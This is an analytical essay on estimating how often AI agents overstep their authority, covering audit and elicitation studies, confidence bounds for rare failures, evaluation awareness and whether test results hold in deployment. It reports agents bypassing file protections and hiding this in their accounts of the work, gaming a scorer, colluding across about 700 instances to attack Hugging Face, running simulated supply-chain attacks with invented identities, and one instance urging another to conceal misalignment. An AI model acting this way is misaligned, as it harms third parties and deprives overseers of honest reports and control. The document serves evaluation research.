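The 19.51% is also not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because Qu and colleagues built *SNARE* to search for scenarios in which agents overstep. It groups scenarios by the kind of overstep they make possible and by how the user expresses permission, from an explicit yes through silence to an explicit no. For each combination, the program tracks its estimate of how often the agent oversteps and how uncertain that estimate is. It draws a plausible rate for each combination at random, runs the combinations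 with the highest draws and updates its estimates. Combinations that produce more oversteps therefore tend to get more runs, although each of the 24 kinds of overstep gets a minimum number. The program also adds one or two small nudges towards overstepping to each scenario.

This makes *SNARE* a way to elicit tendencies. It searches for situations in which the agent will overstep without being asked to. The results can help a manager decide where to put checks, such as on tasks that involve stored passwords. To estimate how many times the agent will overstep in a week, the manager would need rates measured on roughly the same mix of tasks that the agent will meet.

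### The size of an overstep and the harm it does

A rate counts each overstep once, however serious it is. If the maintenance agent merges a spelling correction on its own, it breaks an explicit rule but harms nobody. If it deletes an old settings file while tidying, it may barely exceed its instructions and still destroy the only copy of the company's passwords.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) use one scale from 1 to 10 to measure how far the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and another to measure the impact of its actions. They start from real coding sessions that programmers have made public. They cut a session partway through and have a second language model, the auditor, continue it by playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's commands. The auditor model also serves as the judge, and it scores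 only what the agent does after the cut.

They tried three situations on 100 sessions and three models, which makes 900 audits:

| Situation | What counts as an overstep | Rate across the three models | Model with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own login fails, and a colleague's login is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The user asks only "how" and "why" questions | Changing files while answering | 6–31% | Kimi K3 |
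| The file that the agent needs to edit is read-only | Getting round the protection | 87–94% | GPT-5.6 Terra |

Most of the oversteps were mild. About seven in ten audits received the lowest possible overall score, and the three models' averages were between 1.38 and 1.53. Those averages are too close to help anyone choose between the models, but the models differed clearly in individual situations. For example, Kimi K3 was twice as likely as the next model to treat a question as an instruction.

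The rates above 87% are weaker evidence of overstepping than they look, because an agent that finds a read-only file may reasonably think somebody set the permission by mistake. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a written project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped getting round the protection entirely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits. In one audit, Kimi K3 acknowledged the rule and then reasoned that it needed "to work around it". As in *Overeager Coding Agents*, rules in the instructions helped, though they did not stop every model from overstepping.

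The low rates for the colleague's login have the opposite problem. In several audits, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the login, so it had no opportunity to misuse it. Lim and Neo accept this because forcing the agent to see the login would make the scenario less realistic. The rate per opportunity must be higher than 1–6%, but calculating it would require counting the audits in which the login appeared.

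The audits also show why testers should not rely on an agent's description of its work. In one audit, GPT-5.6 Terra found that an ordinary permission change did not unlock a file, and correctly concluded that someone had locked it deliberately. It removed the lock and made its edit, describing each step as a routine repair, then carried on for about sixty messages without mentioning that it had removed the lock.

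Automatic judges also have limits. A person who checked ten of the verdicts on question-only sessions disagreed with three. In those three sessions, the agent had edited only comments or documentation. The person thought these edits didn't matter, but the written rule counted any edit. A company that writes down what its agent may do will have to settle many small points like this before its measured rates of overstepping are meaningful.

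### An attack that takes many steps

A coding agent can usually overstep with a command or two. In September, AISI reported on a much longer kind of overstep in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that the real target relies on. In July, an agent that AISI was testing had tried such an attack on the live internet and failed. For the September report, AISI used a simulation, so no live system was at risk.

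Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how an attack unfolded. After a summary of earlier failed attempts, the model proposed an attack on a target outside the test. It chose a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented identities to submit the code under. To win the reviewer's trust, it first sent harmless contributions and had other invented identities post supportive comments. The reviewer then accepted the malicious code.

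AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then changed the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

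These percentages count completed attacks, so they reflect both tendency and ability. A less capable model might start attacks just as often but fail to deceive the reviewer. The gap between Astra and Sol may therefore partly reflect a difference in ability, and GPT-5.5's zero could reflect low ability, a low tendency to attack, or both. AISI does say that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the other two models, which suggests some difference in tendency. Reporting the rate of attempted attacks as well would help show how large that difference is.

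Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Whether these runs count as oversteps depends on how vague answers are treated under the written authority. On a strict reading they do, because nobody had extended the scope. But a company that wants its agent to ask should at least record the question, and should not use an automatic reply in place of a decision.

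OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports the opposite ranking of the same two models in a different setting. In tests in realistic browsing and office environments, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. Both findings can be true, since a model can be more careful with a customer's files and more aggressive in a hacking exercise. Neither measures how well Astra stays within its authority in general. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its own results, because the model may have behaved differently once it noticed signs that the environment was artificial.

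### Counting oversteps in use

Records of real use avoid an artificial setting, but it is again hard to tell how many of them gave the agent a chance to overstep. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on Anthropic's search for models that had reached the open internet when they should not have. The search found four cases, all from security evaluations that the same outside partner had built. Hardly any of the transcripts can have come from an environment that was meant to be sealed but was accidentally connected, so four in 481 million is not a useful rate.

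These cases are also debatable evidence of tendency. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they may have thought they were attacking practice targets. Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site from which programmers download shared code. The harm was real, but the model might have behaved differently had it known the harm would be real.

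Incidents are still useful as material for new tests. Mowshowitz notes in his commentary that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which sets out its evaluations of the model, has a section on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries. Mythos 5 had done this kind of thing. A test can repeat the situation a known number of times, so evaluators can calculate how often the model oversteps, which is hard to do from an accident because the number of opportunities is unclear. AISI also found information from earlier incidents valuable, but Help Net Security quotes its warning that a full assessment also requires spotting failures that no earlier model has shown.

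Counts from use also depend on how much the monitors detect. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors, but did not think them strong enough to invalidate its arguments about alignment risk. If a company's agent becomes better at acting unseen and its recorded oversteps fall in the same month, the monitors may simply be missing more of them.

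### Too little initiative and too much

The agent that oversteps least often is not always the best one. A maintenance agent that asked an engineer about every change, however small, would never overstep, but nobody would want to use it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built their formal model of propensities around this point.

They begin with a standard model of capability:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

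Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and greater ability always raises the chance of success.

For a propensity, each task has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and success depends on lying between them:

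P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency. The first logistic term is small when the tendency is too weak for the task, and the second is small when the tendency is too strong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call the formula bilogistic because it multiplies two logistic functions. They choose the constant A so that success is certain in the middle of the band. They also make the slope steeper for narrow bands so that the chance of success at either limit stays near one half. To do this, they replace a with a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band.

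One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average. A reckless system would choose the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one would take the $10, so only a moderate attitude to risk gives the right answer.

The same arithmetic works for initiative. Suppose a routine repair suits agents between −2 and 1 on a scale from −3 (always asks) to 3 (never asks), with *a* = 1. An agent at −0.5, the middle of the band, handles the repair correctly every time. An agent at 1 has about a 55% chance of handling it correctly, and an agent at 2 has about a 14% chance.

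If the upper limit is infinite, the second term becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the capability model. A capability has no ideal band because having more of it never makes a task harder. For a flat prohibition, the lower limit should be removed in the same way. No task requires the maintenance agent to have a minimum readiness to use stored credentials, so for that rule a weaker tendency is always at least as good. The band is more useful for judging whether an agent asks too much or too little.

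Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimate θ by giving a model roughly 250 easy multiple-choice questions, each labelled with its limits, and finding the value that best explains the answers. They tested 12 language models on four propensities, using prompts to push each model towards one extreme or the other. In most cases the estimates followed the prompts closely.

They then tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On a set of questions where half had no answer in the accompanying text, predictors that used only capabilities averaged between 0.67 and 0.69. Adding the model's tendency to answer beyond its knowledge raised these averages by just under 0.02. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding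 propensities made no significant difference when the predictor was trained on questions from the same benchmark, but raised the score by 0.019 when it was not.

These gains are small and come from models answering questions, not from agents with tools and credentials. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, but leave this for later work. The battery that Romero and colleagues built on the same bilogistic model has more than 8,000 questions. A second language model, labelling them independently, gave exactly the intended limits for 30.5% and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This checks the questions and does not measure any AI system. For now, the bilogistic model is more useful to the manager as a reminder to record unnecessary requests for approval than for calculating a grade.

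### One model, several rates

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes several figures for destructive or unauthorised behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, gives a failure rate of 0.8% in a test of destructive actions in live systems. In coding sessions that testers had partly written in advance, the rate of destructive behaviour was 18–25%. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model).

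The second figure makes the model look worse than the last, though both are accurate, because the figures count different acts and a completion seldom offers any chance to misbehave. Comparing models on the same test is safer. The model did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on the first test (25.0%) and better than Claude Opus 4.6 on the second (40–48%), which is reasonable evidence of improvement in those situations. But Astra and Sol ranked in opposite orders on different tests, so a comparison from one test may not hold on another.

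The manager could ask for results in this form. The numbers are invented, and each row covers 100 runs in which the agent has a working key and knows what it opens.

| Condition | Attempts to merge | Completed merges |
|---|---|---|
| Ban stated, engineer available | 0 | 0 |
| Ban stated, urgent and nobody answers | 4 | 3 |
| Ban not stated, engineer available | 11 | 8 |
| Ban not stated, urgent and nobody answers | 25 | 18 |

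The agent attempts a merge in 10% of the 400 runs, but the rates for the separate conditions range from 0% to 25%. The average also doesn't show the most useful finding, which is that the agent attempts far fewer merges when it has been told the rule. Knowing the separate rates, the manager can put the ban in every set of instructions and arrange for somebody to answer urgent requests at night. The table omits how serious each merge was and how often the agent asked for help it did not need, so the testers should record those too.

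## What a low observed rate supports

In the invented results above, the maintenance agent never tried to merge its own code in the 100 runs where its instructions stated the ban and an engineer was available. An agent that tried in 1% of such runs would have about a 37% chance of making no attempts in 100. Observing zero attempts therefore only puts an upper limit on the plausible true rate, and that limit depends on the number of runs.

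### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent oversteps with the same probability p on every task, and that what it does on one task has no bearing on the others. The chance that it completes n tasks without an overstep is:

(1 − p)^n

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find an upper bound at 95% confidence, testers look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

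(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, ln(0.01) is about −4.6, so the bound is about 4.6/n.

| Tasks without an overstep | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.5% |
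| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.46% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.0015% |

If an agent completes 300 tasks without overstepping, its true overstep rate could still be 1%, which at 500 tasks a day would mean about five oversteps every day. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, the company would need about 300,000 clean tasks, or 600 days of the agent's normal workload. At 99% confidence, it would need about 460,000.

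The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If many companies calculated a bound this way, no more than about one in 20 would set it below their agent's true rate. It does not mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being under the bound. To calculate that chance, the manager would also need some view of how likely different rates seemed before the test.

### Two oversteps in 1,000 tasks

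The agent's test on ordinary tasks was not clean, since it overstepped twice in 1,000 tasks. The method is the same, except that testers now look for the rate at which two or fewer oversteps would have a 5% chance. If λ is the expected number of oversteps in the whole test, and the rate is low, the chance of two or fewer is:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

The three terms in the bracket correspond to zero, one and two oversteps. The expression equals 0.05 when λ is about 6.3, so the upper bound is 6.3 in 1,000, or 0.63%. The observed rate is 0.2%. At 500 tasks a day, the best estimate is one overstep a day and the upper bound is about three.

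The true rate could also be lower than the test suggests. An agent with a rate of only 0.036% would overstep at least twice in 5% of such tests, and in service it would overstep about once every five or six days. The test result is therefore consistent with anything from roughly one overstep a week to three a day. Running more tasks would narrow that range, but only slowly, because oversteps are so rare.

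### Choosing what to count

These bounds assume that every task is a separate piece of evidence. Often it is not. Testers might write 50 tasks and run the agent 20 times on each, which makes 1,000 runs. If the agent behaves well the first time it meets a task, it will probably behave well the next 19 times too, so the repeats add less than their number suggests. Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the number of runs by:

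1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 runs provide only as much evidence as about 95 independent ones. A clean record would then support a bound of about 3.2%, ten times the 0.3% the manager might have calculated. The remedy is to write more tasks instead of repeating the old ones.

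The rate per task also depends on how often the agent has an opportunity to overstep. If only 40 of the 1,000 tasks offered a working key, the agent overstepped in 5% of those, with an upper bound of about 15%. The bound of 0.63% per task is still usable as long as the agent's real work offers a key just as rarely, in about 20 tasks a day. If a new tool makes a key available in 200 tasks a day, the estimate rises from one overstep a day to ten, and the bound from three to about 30, even though the agent's tendency hasn't changed. A manager who had recorded only the rate per task could not have predicted this increase.

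A clean record can be weak evidence of a low rate if the agent had few opportunities to misbehave. If 300 clean tasks included only 12 such opportunities, they rule out only rates above 22% per opportunity, at 95% confidence.

The manager also needs to know whether the two oversteps happened in the same task. The agent might have used a stored key and then merged its change with it. In that case, only one task in 1,000 went wrong, and the upper bound on the share of such tasks is 0.47%. Counting the two actions as independent events would exaggerate how much the testers had learned, as it would for the 19 actions that AISI found in 10 runs. But dropping the second overstep would understate how much went wrong in that task, so testers should report the share of tasks with at least one overstep and the number of oversteps in each of those tasks.

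### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

A rate can be very misleading when nobody knows how many opportunities there were for the behaviour. For example, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In three incidents, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

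Three in 141,006 is about 0.002%, and the method above gives an upper bound of 0.0055%. Neither figure measures the models' propensity to attack real organisations, because a model in a properly sealed environment had no opportunity to attack one. Anthropic counted runs in which access was possible, and some of those may not have had a working connection. If 60 runs had one, the estimated propensity would be a thousand times higher than if 60,000 did. BTW Media objects to the percentage for similar reasons and adds that the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date.

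The numerator is uncertain as well. The three incidents involved six runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four attempts at one exercise. Those four runs shared a target and a misleading coincidence of names, so they are far from independent. When events are this rare, one missed case also changes the count considerably. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, and it found them only while gathering material for METR to review.

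Even the number of connected runs might be too large a denominator. In three of the four incidents, the model looked elsewhere only after it had failed to solve the exercise or lost access to its target. A connected model that solved the exercise quickly had little reason to look elsewhere.

The models responded to signs that their targets were real in different ways:

| Model | How it interpreted the signs | What it did |
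|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | Carried on, downloading and altering user records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noticed signs of the real internet, then decided that it was simulated | Published a malicious package and used a security firm's leaked credentials |
| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
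| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Nearly always treated the machines as part of the exercise | Tried eight times to abandon the task, which a fault prevented, and broke into a third party's machine |

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three models it then knew were involved, had stopped by itself. In September it withdrew much of this reassurance. It had restarted the research model many times from the point where the model recognised the company, allowing up to ten further actions each time, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of these replays.

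The original stop was thus a single favourable result from a process in which the model usually carried on. Whether it would have stopped soon afterwards again depends on whether its decisions were independent. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have had about a two-thirds chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

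The replays also show how much a model's rate depends on what it has just read. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A banner on the company's system prohibiting access cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. A direct prohibition in the instructions cut the rate to zero.

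Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Separate copies of the model, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted such results as signs of the real internet about 1% of the time. Further evidence that the internet was real changed what it wrote more than what it did. It gave up its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live. A reminder of the task's scope stopped it in 90% of replays if it had just read the reminder, but in 40% if three turns had passed.

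Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise that models can solve only by going outside its scope. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is much too large to be chance, though the difference between those two could easily be. But the 82% is no better than 0.002% as a forecast for ordinary use, because the program running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work presents a task that can't be solved within its scope.

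One published rate of zero should also be reported with an upper bound. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, while a version that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. The error range for that version, roughly 26% to 52%, matches a sample of about 50 runs. If each of the other models also had 50 runs, the true rate for each could still be as high as about 6%.

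### How much testing a very low rate needs

Confirming a very low failure rate by testing can take impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would fail about once every ten billion hours on average. Testing a single copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel until one failed would take 114 years.

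Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. Extending that trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults become so rare that testers hardly ever encounter them.

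The maintenance agent doesn't need a failure rate of one in a billion, and testers can run many copies of it at once. If each task took an hour, 1,000 copies could finish 300,000 tasks in less than two weeks. The harder part would be writing 300,000 tasks that differ enough to count separately, and checking the results. Butler and Finelli warn that judging whether a program's answer is correct often takes much longer than running the program.

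A manager who wants no oversteps at all would need an impractical amount of testing. At 500 tasks a day, the agent would do 182,500 tasks in a year. To have a 95% chance of a year without an overstep, its rate would have to be below about 1 in 3.6 million tasks. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence would take about 10.7 million test tasks without an overstep. That is 58 times the year's work, and the multiple would be the same for a week or a decade.

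A Bayesian calculation, which starts from a view of how likely each rate was before the test, looks hardly more encouraging. If the manager begins by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and the agent then completes n clean tasks, the chance that its next n tasks are also clean is:

(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

That is barely more than half. A manager with good reasons to expect a low rate could justify more confidence, but those reasons would have to come from somewhere other than the count.

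Littlewood and Strigini addressed the same difficulty in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They were responding to requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour, as they later recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). In the 1993 paper, they point out that the requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers usually do not rigorously demonstrate that they have met them. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that engineers can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

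Statistical testing is still useful. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at the standard's strictest safety level. The standard also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Testing the maintenance agent on a few thousand varied tasks can show whether it would overstep daily or monthly, but not that it never will. If one overstep would be intolerable, the company has to prevent it by other means, such as removing the key.

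### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

Counting only records whether the agent overstepped on each task. Two tasks with no observed overstep can still differ greatly. For example, an agent might overstep once in 20 repeats of one and once in a million repeats of the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences, which a count misses, to predict failures at scales too large to test.

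Jones and colleagues call a single request to a language model a query. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. When a model receives many queries, much of the risk comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers found that these highest probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

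To make a forecast, testers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The testers rank the queries by score and take the top ten. Scores this extreme tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The testers fit a line to the ten points, extend it to the number of queries they expect in deployment, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

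Invented figures for the maintenance agent illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose testers repeat each task many times and find that the agent oversteps 1% of the time on the worst task in 100 and 5% of the time on the worst in 1,000. The scores are −1.53 and −1.10, so the score rises by 0.43 for each tenfold increase in tasks. If that trend continues, two more tenfold increases bring the score to −0.24 for the worst task in 100,000, which corresponds to a probability of about 28%. At 500 tasks a day, the agent would meet a task that risky about once every 200 days. A test that ran 1,000 tasks once each could easily have missed the danger.

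Running the same task 100 times does little to tighten a bound on the behavior's rate across tasks, but it lets testers measure that task's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the task produces the behavior on a given run.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries designed to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer feel safe without good reason.

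Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave a model up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned. On questions where the probability of the misaligned choice never exceeded 50% in the test sample, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to serve as a warning, but they caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions like these may not match its behaviour on more open tasks.

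The method is harder to use with agents. Jones and colleagues could often read a probability directly from the model's calculations, but that isn't possible for an overstep that takes 30 actions, and repeating a long task hundreds of times takes a lot of computation. The method also needs several tasks on which the agent sometimes oversteps, because it cannot fit a line to observed rates that are all zero. It also fails if the work in deployment differs from the work in the test. Jones and colleagues assumed that both came from the same source, and their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

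### Credit for past operation

An agent already in service builds up a record far longer than most tests. For conventional systems, safety standards let engineers count such records as evidence under strict conditions. IEC 61508 and its counterpart for road vehicles, ISO 26262, call this "proven in use". DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, calls it "product service history".

The standards differ in detail, but all require past use to resemble the proposed use. Under IEC 61508, engineers need documented experience with a specific configuration, in conditions the same as, or close enough to, the new ones. ISO 26262 requires them to account for changes to the item or to how people use it. Under DO-178C, an applicant has to show that the earlier service was relevant and long enough, that the software stayed under configuration control, and that people reported problems reliably.

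A change to an agent can easily make much of its record irrelevant. If the maintenance agent has worked for 200 days without a recorded overstep, its 100,000 tasks give an upper bound of 1 in 33,000 on its overstep rate. But if the supplier replaced the underlying model on day 150, the present agent did only the last 25,000 tasks, and the bound is four times as high. A new tool or new instructions could have the same effect.

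The bound also doubles if the company's monitoring detects only half of all oversteps. If nobody has measured the detection rate, the company has no sound way to correct the bound.

Past supervision matters too. If an engineer had to approve every consequential action for those 200 days, and the agent could not bypass the approval step, the absence of completed oversteps shows that the control worked but gives little idea of how the agent would have behaved without it. The company could learn more from the merges the agent attempted and the approval step blocked, if it kept a record of them.

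## Whether tested behaviour carries over to deployment

A correctly calculated overstep rate can still be a bad forecast. The maintenance agent's upper bound of 0.63% per task holds only if the agent behaves in service as it did in the test. It may behave differently because it recognised the test, its work has changed, an outsider has given it instructions, or people have stopped watching it so closely. In an incident in July 2026, behaviour departed far from what people expected.

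### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing agents on tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in attacking software through a specified flaw. From 8 July, agents in the test got out of a closed test environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) identifies two models. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial product. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and did not intend to release. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI ran both without its cyber classifiers, its production instructions or the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions in its products.

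Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found each other on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and 5% on Sol.

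The agents apparently wanted to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They had worked out the right answers another way, but believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had never set up this check. The agents hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer.

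The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One declined to take part. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 30,000, the 700 that attacked were 2.3% of the total. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. This second figure is much closer to the rate at which agents overstep when they have the opportunity. However, a confidence bound on it would be wrong if it treated the 533 agents as independent trials, because the agents were recruiting one another.

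### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, more test runs will make the estimate of its misbehaviour rate more precise but no closer to the rate in deployment.

Evaluators usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting unprompted mentions of the possibility in its reasoning. They can also show the model records of tests and of real use and ask it to tell them apart, which measures how well it can recognise a test when asked.

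In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this kind of awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run, so a figure for one version of a model may not hold for the next. More recently, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI warns in its system card against treating the fall as good news, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

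Unspoken awareness matters more because it can hide a much larger error. Suppose the maintenance agent oversteps in 2% of test runs, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of the runs, its rate in the others is 2% divided by 0.57, or 3.5%. If it recognises 16%, the rate is 2.4%. Both corrections are small. But if it recognises 95% of the runs and mentions this in only 16% of all runs, testers would see the same 16% as in the previous case, while its rate when unaware would be 40%.

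Awareness of being tested does not always change behaviour. In June, METR (2026) observed substantial situational awareness in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, yet the model cheated conspicuously. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and wrote about its scorer at length. In Anthropic's replays of its own incidents, evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. These cases only partly support the claim, because knowing that a task is a hacking exercise is different from suspecting that someone is checking your conduct.

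An experiment that suppressed a model's awareness of being tested gives more direct evidence. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that researchers altered the model's internal activity so that it voiced this awareness in 0–40% of cases instead of about 80%. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Awareness had apparently been reducing misaligned behaviour, but at least 91% of behaviour showed no misalignment even when awareness was suppressed. Altering a model's internals can also have side effects, so the change in awareness may not explain the whole rise.

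The manager could check whether the agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested by comparing test runs in which it mentions a test with those in which it does not. More realistic tests would also help. According to the Longterm Wiki, OpenAI found in December 2025 that models said they were being tested far less often in evaluations based on production use than in its pre-deployment evaluations. The manager's company could build realistic tests from last year's bug reports by restoring the code to its state at the time and replacing the real keys with dummies.

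If a later version of the agent behaves much better in tests, the manager has to consider whether it has improved or is hiding its bad tendencies. METR said it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already told METR that the model had tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks nobody can settle the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a company that merely buys an agent doesn't have.

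### When the work changes

An agent's overall rate is an average over the conditions it meets. If the testers have measured each condition separately, they can recalculate the average for a different mix of work:

rate in service = sum over conditions of (share of opportunities × rate in that condition)

In the invented results, when the maintenance agent's instructions stated the ban, it attempted a merge in none of the runs where an engineer was available and in 4% of those where the task was urgent and nobody answered. If urgent cases make up 10% of its opportunities, the expected rate is 0.4%. In a week of outages they might make up half, and the same agent's rate would be 2%. If somebody also left the ban out of the instructions, it would attempt a merge in 11% of cases where an engineer was available and 25% of urgent ones, for an average of 18%.

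The formula does not help with a condition that nobody has tested. OpenAI did not build its test of how readily agents compromise outside systems during ExploitGym until after the incident. Several conditions turned out to affect how readily agents did this.

Agents' use of the message board varied with task length and difficulty. OpenAI had let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the board. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A test made up of short, solvable tasks would have missed most of this behaviour.

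The instructions and software mattered even more. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its level in the research setup. If that holds up, customers face much less of this behaviour than the incident suggests. But a low rate measured in the production setup could then understate the same model's rate in research a hundredfold.

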